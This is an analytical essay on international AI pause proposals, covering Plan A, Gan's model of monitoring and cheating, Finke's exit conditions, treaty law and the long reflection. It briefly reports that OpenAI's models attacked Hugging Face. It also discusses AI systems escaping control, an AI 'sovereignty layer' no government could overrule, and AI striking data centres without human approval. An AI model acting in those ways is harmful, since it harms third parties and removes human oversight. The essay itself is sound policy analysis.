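Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their agreement is authoritarian by comparing it with what they expect to happen without it. If a company learned to control superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten people might hold more power than any government in history, with very little public oversight. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks unrestricted development is safe for freedom. It is less persuasive as an argument against a short pause or strict national regulation, which might prevent the same concentration of power with less surveillance. Scher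 and colleagues also think nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. If they are right, a race is more likely to end with no human in control than with a few people in power.

How bad a police state would be also depends on whether it could end. Barnett worried about damage that outlasts the regime, and noted that people in eastern Germany still vote differently from those in the west. The East German state did collapse after four decades, but its citizens could see a richer and freer country next door, and many escaped to it. People under a world state would have no other country to compare it with or escape to. Bostrom made a similar point in 2019 when he warned that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He did not say whether the benefits of global governance and surveillance outweigh such dangers.

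In 2026 Bostrom listed more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is by creating a strong control apparatus. A pause might also come too early, so that people decided it was pointless and refused to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI into military projects with less oversight. Development could move to the least cooperative countries, or jump ahead dangerously when the pause ended. During the pause, the world would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other risks that better AI might have reduced.

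One commenter replied that much of this list describes pauses that fail, which is no argument against one that succeeds. That is true, but people who campaign for a pause can't choose whether it succeeds. The commenter's stronger argument is that the world already controls nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control.

The nuclear comparison holds for large data centres, but the world has tolerated several failures of nuclear control. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence built in violation of their agreement could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. Moderate controls have kept the number of nuclear powers small, but preventing any violation of an AI pause for decades would probably take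 much harsher controls.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper as a whole, calling its position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. Bostrom does stress the harm of delay, since people who die of old age or disease in the meantime would miss any cures that AI might bring. But in many of his models, the best option is a short pause, of months or a few years, once developers can build human-level AI.

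Bostrom also thinks the danger depends on who pauses. If the leading company slows down by itself, the pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. He also describes a middle option, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. That deal would need neither a world authority nor a ban on research, but it would have to end before training became cheap enough to hide.

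## Plan A and how long a verified pause could hold

The AI Futures Project proposes a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would last longer than the one Bostrom describes. *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, describes year by year how the two governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen.

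### How Plan A would work

In the story, the United States proposes the deal and China accepts in 2029, partly because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how each side would check the other. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones (the group expects to find 98.5 percent), and then move the chips into licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

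Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that inspectors might also come from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Data centres that only answer customers' questions would keep those questions private. Those that train new models would publish everything they do, so that outsiders, too, could look for dangerous methods.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt the development of stronger models at once, but Plan A lets development continue for several years. Companies train better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The pause begins in 2035, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and lasts until 2040. During the pause, huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

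The group doubts that the deal would survive a longer delay, so it doesn't aim for one. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, a nuclear weapons treaty that expired in 2026, and the Iran deal, which the United States soon left. The group also estimates that chips the inspectors missed could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade.

### Gan's shrinking response window

Even five years may be too long for the pause itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner than if it had cheated from the beginning.

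The time this takes determines the response window, which is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own development. At first the window is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. About 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to learn, so its progress slows. By month 24 the window has fallen to 5.74 months.

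A shorter window requires more monitoring. Suppose inspectors would discover secret development at an average rate of *m* times a month. Over a window of *w* months, their chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. A cheater caught in time ends up in a race, so cheating is a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. For that gamble to be worth no more than complying, the inspectors need

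*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*.

With a 12-month window, this is about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months. That rate is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Governments that could not tolerate that risk would need much more monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept more monitoring than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Monitoring at that rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months.

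| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0, than by paying for enough monitoring to keep the pause going.

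Negotiators could postpone that date. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means that no agreement can start. Delays in responding shorten the pause, which can hold only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart.

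All of these dates fall well short of Plan A's 60 months. The figure of 31.8 months is slightly too pessimistic for a pause that long, because it comes from Gan's example of a 36-month pause, which would be about to end by then anyway. For a 60-month pause, his equations give a limit of roughly month 37 if monitoring costs half as much.

### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan presents the dates as consequences of his inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He says the values he gives to survival and to strategic control are not based on evidence. His monitoring cost is illustrative, and he took the follower's lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The general pattern of a shrinking window is more robust than the dates, because it holds for any follower that can do its own research with a growing supply of chips.

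The model also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first. The follower would have little reason to cheat if only the first country to reach that level gained a decisive advantage, but a strong reason if it could use a brief lead to disable the leader's computers.

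Governments' fear of AI can undermine a pause if it is either very strong or very weak. Gan's agreement depends on the threat of resuming a dangerous race if a country cheats. In his simulation, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leading country believed that figure, it would at first rather let a cheater get ahead than race, and the cheater would know it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the countries think the danger is much lower, neither will give up much to avoid a race, so the agreement fails almost immediately.

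Even when cooperation is possible in the model, it isn't guaranteed. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still the best response.

### What a cap on chips would change

Gan's example is a poor match for Plan A in some respects. He assumes compute grows fourfold a year, but Plan A's own projections, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, have it growing by only 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040. Slower growth would let a pause hold for longer.

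But Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the time available to respond. Under it, new algorithms are published, so China catches up with American methods, and China's share of the world's compute rises from 8 to 20 percent while the American share falls from 80 to 35. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at his baseline monitoring cost. His model also assumes that AI is frozen at an earlier stage than under Plan A. More capable systems do research faster, so Plan A's pause would probably leave less time to respond.

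For countries that are exactly equal, Gan has to measure the window differently, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. He assumes that cheating becomes decisive once it has produced as much progress as a lab makes in the first *L* months of development at full speed. Cooperation can then last until month

*d* = (1 ÷ *g*) × ln[(e^(*gL*) − 1) ÷ (e^(6.89*g*) − 1)],

where *g* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which he takes to be half the growth rate of compute. The first row of the table is Gan's own result for *L* = 12, and the others put slower growth into his formula.

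| Growth of compute during the pause | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year, as in Gan's example | 12 |
| 100 percent a year, the top of Plan A's range | 22 |
| 58 percent a year, the middle of the range | 32 |
| 26 percent a year, the bottom of the range | 60 |
| None | No limit |

At the slowest growth in Plan A's range, the pause could just about last its full five years. If factories made only enough chips to replace old ones, the window would stop shrinking. But a cap on chip production cannot make the agreement workable if the window is too short to begin with. For example, if six months of secret progress were decisive, the pause could not start at any rate of growth.

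A cap on chips also doesn't stop algorithms from improving. Under Plan A, companies can keep looking for new methods, but they must publish them, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. As Forethought points out, a cheater could use all the forbidden methods at once. The window could therefore shrink even if the number of chips stayed the same.

One of the AI Futures Project's reasons for letting compute grow is that secret projects can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. Another is that larger models may be safer than smaller ones with cleverer methods, if people can still read the larger models' reasoning. Tom Davidson, who raised the problem for Forethought, would nevertheless start by banning new AI chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He argues that governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but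 would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The AI Futures Project agrees, in a list of open questions called *Additional research for Plan A*, that limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

### If the agreement breaks down

Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". By 2040, the world would have about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030. He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the final jump to superintelligence about five times as fast, so a jump that would have taken a year in 2030 could take about a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate of about three times as fast, which would make the same jump take four or five days. Under either estimate, inspectors who took a week to confirm their suspicions would be too late.

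Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China each build their new data centres where the other can easily destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular coded messages from the rival to keep running. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the new data centres and return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

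Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would here discourage a country from enforcing the agreement. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a cheating country's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry.

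A failed pause can leave the world worse off than before, as *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns. The leading country may also have lost its lead.

A short pause that ends on schedule is much more promising. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36. Most of the benefit comes early, so the two countries could agree to restart before cheating became too tempting. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to reach top-expert AI also ends the danger from the other country's systems. If it doesn't, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

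### Too short or too long

Gan's two countries have no authority above them, and either can refuse to pay for the inspections. Such an agreement is more likely to end too soon than to last forever, which weakens the argument that a pause would create a permanent authority. But an early collapse would also reduce how much the pause could do to prevent a catastrophe, so the pause may still not be worth having.

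Many measures that prevent a pause from collapsing early also make it harder to leave. A country whose rival can switch off its chips can't leave as easily as the United States left the Iran deal. *AI breakout time* proposes another remedy, basing the limit on AI development on how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause. This could keep the time available to respond from shrinking, but only if somebody kept tightening the limit.

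Plan A might not end in 2040 either. If researchers have not solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If they have, the plan hands what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI systems. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership would still set policy, but the AI systems would have the final say over nuclear weapons and could stop a government from starting a war or wrecking the agreement. Development would resume under an authority that no government could overrule. The handover would happen only once people were very certain that the systems were aligned, but if they were wrong, they might be unable to take the power back.

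## The conditions that would end an AI pause

People who propose an AI pause usually describe in detail what laboratories must stop doing, but not when they could start again. Some think this can wait. In *What happens after we stop AI?*, a supporter who writes the newsletter The Real AI compares the situation to a house on fire and argues that people can "sort stuff out later". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the question as more pressing. Governments will want to know how a pause would end before they join, and some people think the lack of agreed conditions for ending it could prevent a deal.

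Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which loosen an agreement's restrictions, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. If a relaxation condition were met, governments might raise the limit on training compute from 10^24 operations to 10^25. Finke expects a series of gradual increases, which would in effect end the restriction if the limit became too high to stop anyone. Because algorithms and data would keep improving, his agreement is closer to a slowdown than a halt. He assumes that China and the NATO countries sign it, that some weaker countries do not, and that no government can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a great power would stay in the agreement mainly to protect its reputation.

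### How other treaties end

Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none was written to end once a stated goal was met. Most either run for a set term or let members leave. START had a 15-year term, which the two sides could extend by five years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, was to continue past 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left in 2002 to build missile defences.

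Naming a goal is hard because governments can agree on a restriction without agreeing on the reason for it. One government might join an AI pause because it fears human extinction, and another because it fears mass unemployment. The first might accept a condition for ending the pause that does not address the second's concern.

The Iran nuclear deal, which Finke did not include, came closer to having a goal. The UN missile restrictions were due to end in October 2023, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency never reached that conclusion, so the restrictions ran until October 2023. An AI pause could also have both a goal and an end date. It would end early if the goal was met, and a dispute over whether it had been met would not extend the pause past that date.

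### Finke's tests and grades

Finke judges each possible condition by four tests:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer, or opponents of AI try to stop anyone from satisfying it.
- Verifiability is how easily all the members can tell that the condition has come true.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a country keeps to leave if it changes its mind.
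- Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparation for AI's dangers, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
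| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Few or no incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member's right to withdraw after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions that members choose later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These are rough personal judgements. Finke rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low in the text but differently in the table.

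A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the pause would end on that date whether or not the danger had passed. Companies that expected the pause to lapse could spend its last months preparing to resume at full speed, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

Expert consensus would be the most accurate condition for ending a pause. Governments could appoint a council of AI safety researchers and ask it, for example, how likely unrestricted development is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. But a government that is more or less cautious than the council, or more concerned about unemployment, might hesitate to let it decide. Finke suggests instead giving the council a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and asking only whether researchers have solved them. Governments would have to agree beforehand that solving those problems is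 enough to end the pause.

Finke rates the absence of incidents too highly as a condition for ending a pause. One database he cites recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so governments would have to decide how few incidents would be few enough to end the pause. It is often unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, which makes "high" verifiability doubtful. Somebody who wanted the pause to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. Above all, as Finke stresses, a good record with today's models may be little evidence that much stronger ones would be safe.

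A joint global project would let countries develop AI together instead of racing, and jointly decide how much to spend on safety. But governments might never create it, because it might become more powerful than any of its members. If the pause could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could prolong the pause by staying out, much as one permanent member of the UN Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in force. Proponents of the permanence argument should also worry about this condition more than any other in the table, because the pause could end only once a powerful new institution existed.

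### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

Negotiators might leave out an exit clause because they could not agree on one, or because they never wanted the pause to end. In either case, the general rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply. The convention has been in force since January 1980. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

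Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can leave a treaty, or the members can end it, as the treaty provides or at any time if every member consents. If a treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, Article 56 bars a member from leaving on its own unless the members originally meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In 1997, for example, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that North Korea could not leave unless all the other members consented.

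Where Article 56 allows a country to leave, it must give at least twelve months' notice. This rule is in the article's second paragraph, which AALCO, an intergovernmental organisation for Asian and African countries, reproduces in full.

Article 62 lets a country leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for the country's consent, and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Finke thinks the likeliest example is a country outside the agreement that gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators would almost certainly discuss that possibility, so a member could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. Progress in AI safety would fail the same test, since it is the purpose of a pause. The International Court of Justice also interprets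 the rule narrowly, and in 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use Article 62 to get out of a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams.

A pause without an exit clause would be legally permanent unless every member agreed to end it. A great power could still withdraw, but it would be breaking the law, and the other members might use that to justify sanctions.

### Four months' notice

Finke prefers to let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He derives the figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one company completed a large AI data centre in about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began could resume by the time the outside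 country was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 agreements.

The right figure would change if companies learned to build faster, or if governments tracked chips well enough to detect an outsider's project early. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because such clauses cause disputes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that it did so legally.

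A withdrawal clause can also matter more than the formal rule for ending the pause. If either the United States or China withdrew, the other would be unlikely to keep its own companies paused. Either country could therefore end the pause in about four months, however many votes the agreement required to end it.

### Restrict first, choose the conditions later

Finke lists possible conditions without recommending any single one. He wants a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to loosen the limits. The organisation's conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society, and the members would then have to accept them. If the members could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

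Finke takes this two-stage design from a different Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty on the ozone layer. Its members mostly promised to study the problem, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. He would reverse the order, with limits imposed at once and exit conditions settled later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. Settling the conditions later would also let governments see how safety research fared under the restrictions before deciding how much of it to demand.

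But a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out, since an extension needs agreement. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide instead if unanimity looked unlikely. He leaves open whether they could extend the pause more than once, as the French parliament did with its state of emergency.

He also thinks governments could avoid exit conditions altogether by banning dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, instead of limiting compute. Harmless systems would stay legal, so nobody would need to lift the ban to allow them. However, Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on compute is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before a dangerous system exists.

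### Exit terms in actual proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. But they leave the details open to debate, and the draft's article on duration includes none of these conditions. All members can attend a review conference every three years, but only the United States and China, acting together, can end the restrictions.

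A country can leave the draft agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the remaining members could still attack it for trying to build superintelligence. Finke's notice period is meant to let a departing country compete with a rival, but Scher and colleagues want to prevent that because one country's departure could start a race.

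The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of the most powerful systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It adds in its October 2024 proposal that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems." In the version issued the following February, PauseAI (2025) calls the pause "temporary" but keeps that sentence. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes similarly oppose superintelligence "until or unless" people can control it, and want a standing body to enforce a moratorium. A critic would be right to call this pause potentially permanent, but PauseAI does not hide the possibility.

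In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Governments could keep the prohibition even after both conditions were met. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how much public support would count as strong, so supporters and opponents of AI could each commission a poll and reach opposite conclusions.

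In 2023, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already described a similarly open-ended moratorium, which would last until experts and policymakers were confident about safety. The treaty in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* also relies on expert judgement, but to start a pause, which would begin when government AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable.

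OpenAI's safety policy commits the company to pause development if a model's risk reaches the "critical" level, until it has better controls, according to Fortune (2026). After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, several outside experts thought the models might have reached that level, but as of late July the company had not confirmed it. When a company decides for itself whether such a condition has been met, it can avoid starting a pause as easily as it can end one.

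### Would governments demand proof?

As Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a pause would tend to continue by default if ending it required proof of safety, which he thought might be centuries away. His objection applies to PauseAI's proposal, which would allow training of the most powerful systems only "if their safety can be guaranteed". Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system meets its safety requirements, but Finke notes that many developers treat this as intractable. Better theorem-proving software would solve only part of the problem, because someone would first have to define "safe" precisely enough to state it in a theorem.

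The other proposals require less than proof. Scientists can agree that something is safe without proving it, as they do with aircraft and medicines, and a years-long record of success provides evidence without amounting to proof. Barnett's argument therefore doesn't apply to every pause.

It could still apply to many of them in practice, because good evidence is hard to get. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers. No tester succeeded on all ten questions, but when the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Even a perfect record over 3,000 hours would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that failures happened less than about once in 1,000 hours of similar use.

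High stakes also push governments towards requiring something like proof of safety, even when no law mentions proof. Suppose that ending a pause too early would be 99 times as harmful as keeping it for an unnecessary year. A government that wanted to minimise expected harm should then end the pause only if it was more than 99 percent sure that doing so was safe.

Barnett also described how a pause could continue unofficially. Building nuclear power plants is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990, which he blames partly on increasingly strict regulation. A government could likewise end an AI pause and then grant almost no licenses.

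A lack of proof prolongs a pause only if the pause is set to last until somebody supplies that proof. A pause with a sunset clause would lapse unless its supporters won a vote to renew it.

### How much the default rule matters

Suppose five powers vote on whether to end a pause. Each is 70 percent likely to vote to resume development, and their votes are independent. If all five must agree to end the pause, the probability that it ends is 0.7^5, or 17 percent. If the powers hold the same opinions but the pause lapses unless all five agree to continue it, the probability that it continues is only 0.3^5, or 0.2 percent.

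| Voting rule | Chance that the pause ends if each power is 70 percent likely to vote to resume | Chance that it ends if each is 30 percent likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ends only if all five vote to end it | 17% | 0.2% |
| Ends if at least four vote to end it | 53% | 3% |
| Ends if at least three vote to end it | 84% | 16% |
| Continues only if at least four vote to continue it | 97% | 47% |
| Continues only if all five vote to continue it | 99.8% | 83% |

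Real votes would be correlated, because governments would see much of the same evidence and allies would influence one another. If all five governments always voted the same way, the chance of ending the pause in the first case would be 70 percent under every rule. The choice of rule matters most when governments disagree.

A pause also becomes harder to end as more members have to agree. The draft by Scher and colleagues begins with two decision-makers. If each has a 70 percent chance of voting to resume, both would agree 49 percent of the time. Adding a third would reduce that to 34 percent. China and the 32 NATO countries, voting independently under Article 54's requirement that everyone consent, would all agree less than once in 100,000 votes. NATO countries would coordinate, so the real odds would be much better, but giving every member a veto over ending a pause could easily make it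 permanent.

### The cost of an easy exit

The obvious way to keep a pause from becoming permanent is to let it lapse unless its members renew it, perhaps by a majority that grows with each renewal, as in Ackerman's escalator. The drawback is that the pause could then end too easily, as the right-hand column of the table shows. If all five powers must vote to continue, and each is only 30 percent likely to want to resume, the pause has an 83 percent chance of ending. One government that was overconfident about its own AI, or angry about something unrelated, could end it for everybody.

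A pause with a fixed length may end before the danger does. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. If the necessary research were equally likely to take any length of time up to 20 years, a five-year pause would end too early in three cases out of four. Governments could extend it only if the voting rule allowed it.

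How easy it should be to end a pause depends on whether ending it too early or too late would be worse. Someone who mainly fears an entrenched authority should want the pause to lapse by default and accept that it may end too soon. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should want it to continue by default, even though one stubborn government could then prolong it for years after it is no longer needed.

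Loosening the pause in steps makes the choice less stark. Members could, for example, allow a small increase in the compute limit by simple majority but require much broader agreement to abolish the limit. They could then study the new models before deciding on the next increase, and lower the limit again if the results were alarming. This would work only if each increase was small enough that warning signs appeared before a disaster, because lowering the limit would not remove a dangerous model that somebody had already trained and copied.

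## The long reflection and the charge of begging the question

Most proposed AI pauses would last months, years or at most a few decades. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would put off its largest decisions for centuries or more while it works out what kind of future would be best. Its critics, like critics of an AI pause, object that it would need an authority that might never give up its power. Ord replies that Robin Hanson, one of these critics, has attacked a plan nobody proposed.

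### The proposal

MacAskill starts from the likelihood of moral error. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, including a 2018 interview in which MacAskill points out that Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably hold some moral beliefs that are just as wrong. If they settled other planets before discovering these mistakes, they could spread them across the galaxy and be unable to undo them.

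Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) makes the long reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction or some equally permanent disaster is low and stays low. It then reflects, and finally acts on its conclusions, perhaps by settling other galaxies. MacAskill similarly wanted extinction risks close to zero before the reflection began.

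Estimates of the long reflection's length vary widely. Ord's book suggests "centuries (or more)", and the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years. In one interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another, perhaps a million years. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so he compared 10,000 years to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

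Ord wrote that during the long reflection "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", and he compared the period to the Renaissance. Humanity could act before it finished reflecting, but it would need to be confident in the broad shape of its aims before each step that could lock in much of the future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill adds that societies should stay culturally diverse and that people should be fairly free to move between them, since their moves are evidence about which societies are better.

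Ord gave more detail in a 2026 reply to Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He would ideally like the reflection to last thousands of years, and he is wary of giving it a formal structure. Humanity would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until it had made the risk low or learned that it was unavoidable. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word for any society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future is.

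### When an argument begs the question

An argument begs the question if one of its premises already assumes the conclusion. A critic who argues that a long reflection would never end because no authority ever gives up power has assumed what a supporter doubts. Few arguments are this openly circular. More often, the critic includes the assumption in the description of the proposal. If "long reflection" means a ban on all lasting change, it needs a vast authority by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

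A practical test for begging the question is whether people who doubt the conclusion could still have a reason to accept each premise. In objections to the long reflection, the premises to test are that all change must stop, that the authority's power must be unlimited, and that authorities never yield. A critic can often repair such a premise by replacing "must" or "never" with a probability, which evidence can raise or lower.

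### Would it take a world government that lasts forever?

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Many small local choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse.
2. A long reflection has to prevent such changes for centuries or longer.
3. This takes much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, strong enough to deserve the name "world government".
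4. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper and even ideal.
5. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto it.
6. So there is a real possibility that the reflection would continue forever.

This argument isn't circular, because Hanson doesn't assume that authorities never yield. He concludes only that permanence is a real possibility, and he gives two reasons for it, habit and the veto. The weak point is step 2, which assumes that nearly all lasting change must stop. Ord calls this a straw man, and his book had already said that most progress would continue. But Hanson had some grounds for his reading, since MacAskill, in the 2018 interview, described tens of thousands of years in which people would not be "trying to actually build civilization in one particular way".

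Step 3 is also too strong. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, looks at changes that competition forces on people, such as the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Assadi lists three conditions that could stop such changes: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a community can ignore its competitors.

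Without a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage, competition probably decides the future. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance of no world government, a 60 percent chance of no strong coordination in that case, and an 80 percent chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent. Someone who rejects a world government therefore has to rely on strong coordination or a defensive advantage to protect a reflection.

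Without the assumption that all change must stop, Hanson's argument shows only that a reflection is more likely to need a world authority and to outlast its purpose the more kinds of change it forbids and the longer it forbids them. Hanson grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important actions. A short AI pause would fit that description, so his argument gives little support to the claim that such a pause would become permanent.

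"Forever" can also be treated as a probability. Suppose the authority behind a reflection has the same chance of ending every year.

| Chance of ending in any one year | Chance of surviving 200 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 13% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1 percent | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 percent | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Anything with a constant yearly chance of ending will eventually end. But this is also awkward for supporters of the long reflection. A reflection meant to last 10,000 years would almost certainly collapse early unless its yearly chance of ending was tiny, and an authority that stable would be very hard to remove if people finished reflecting sooner.

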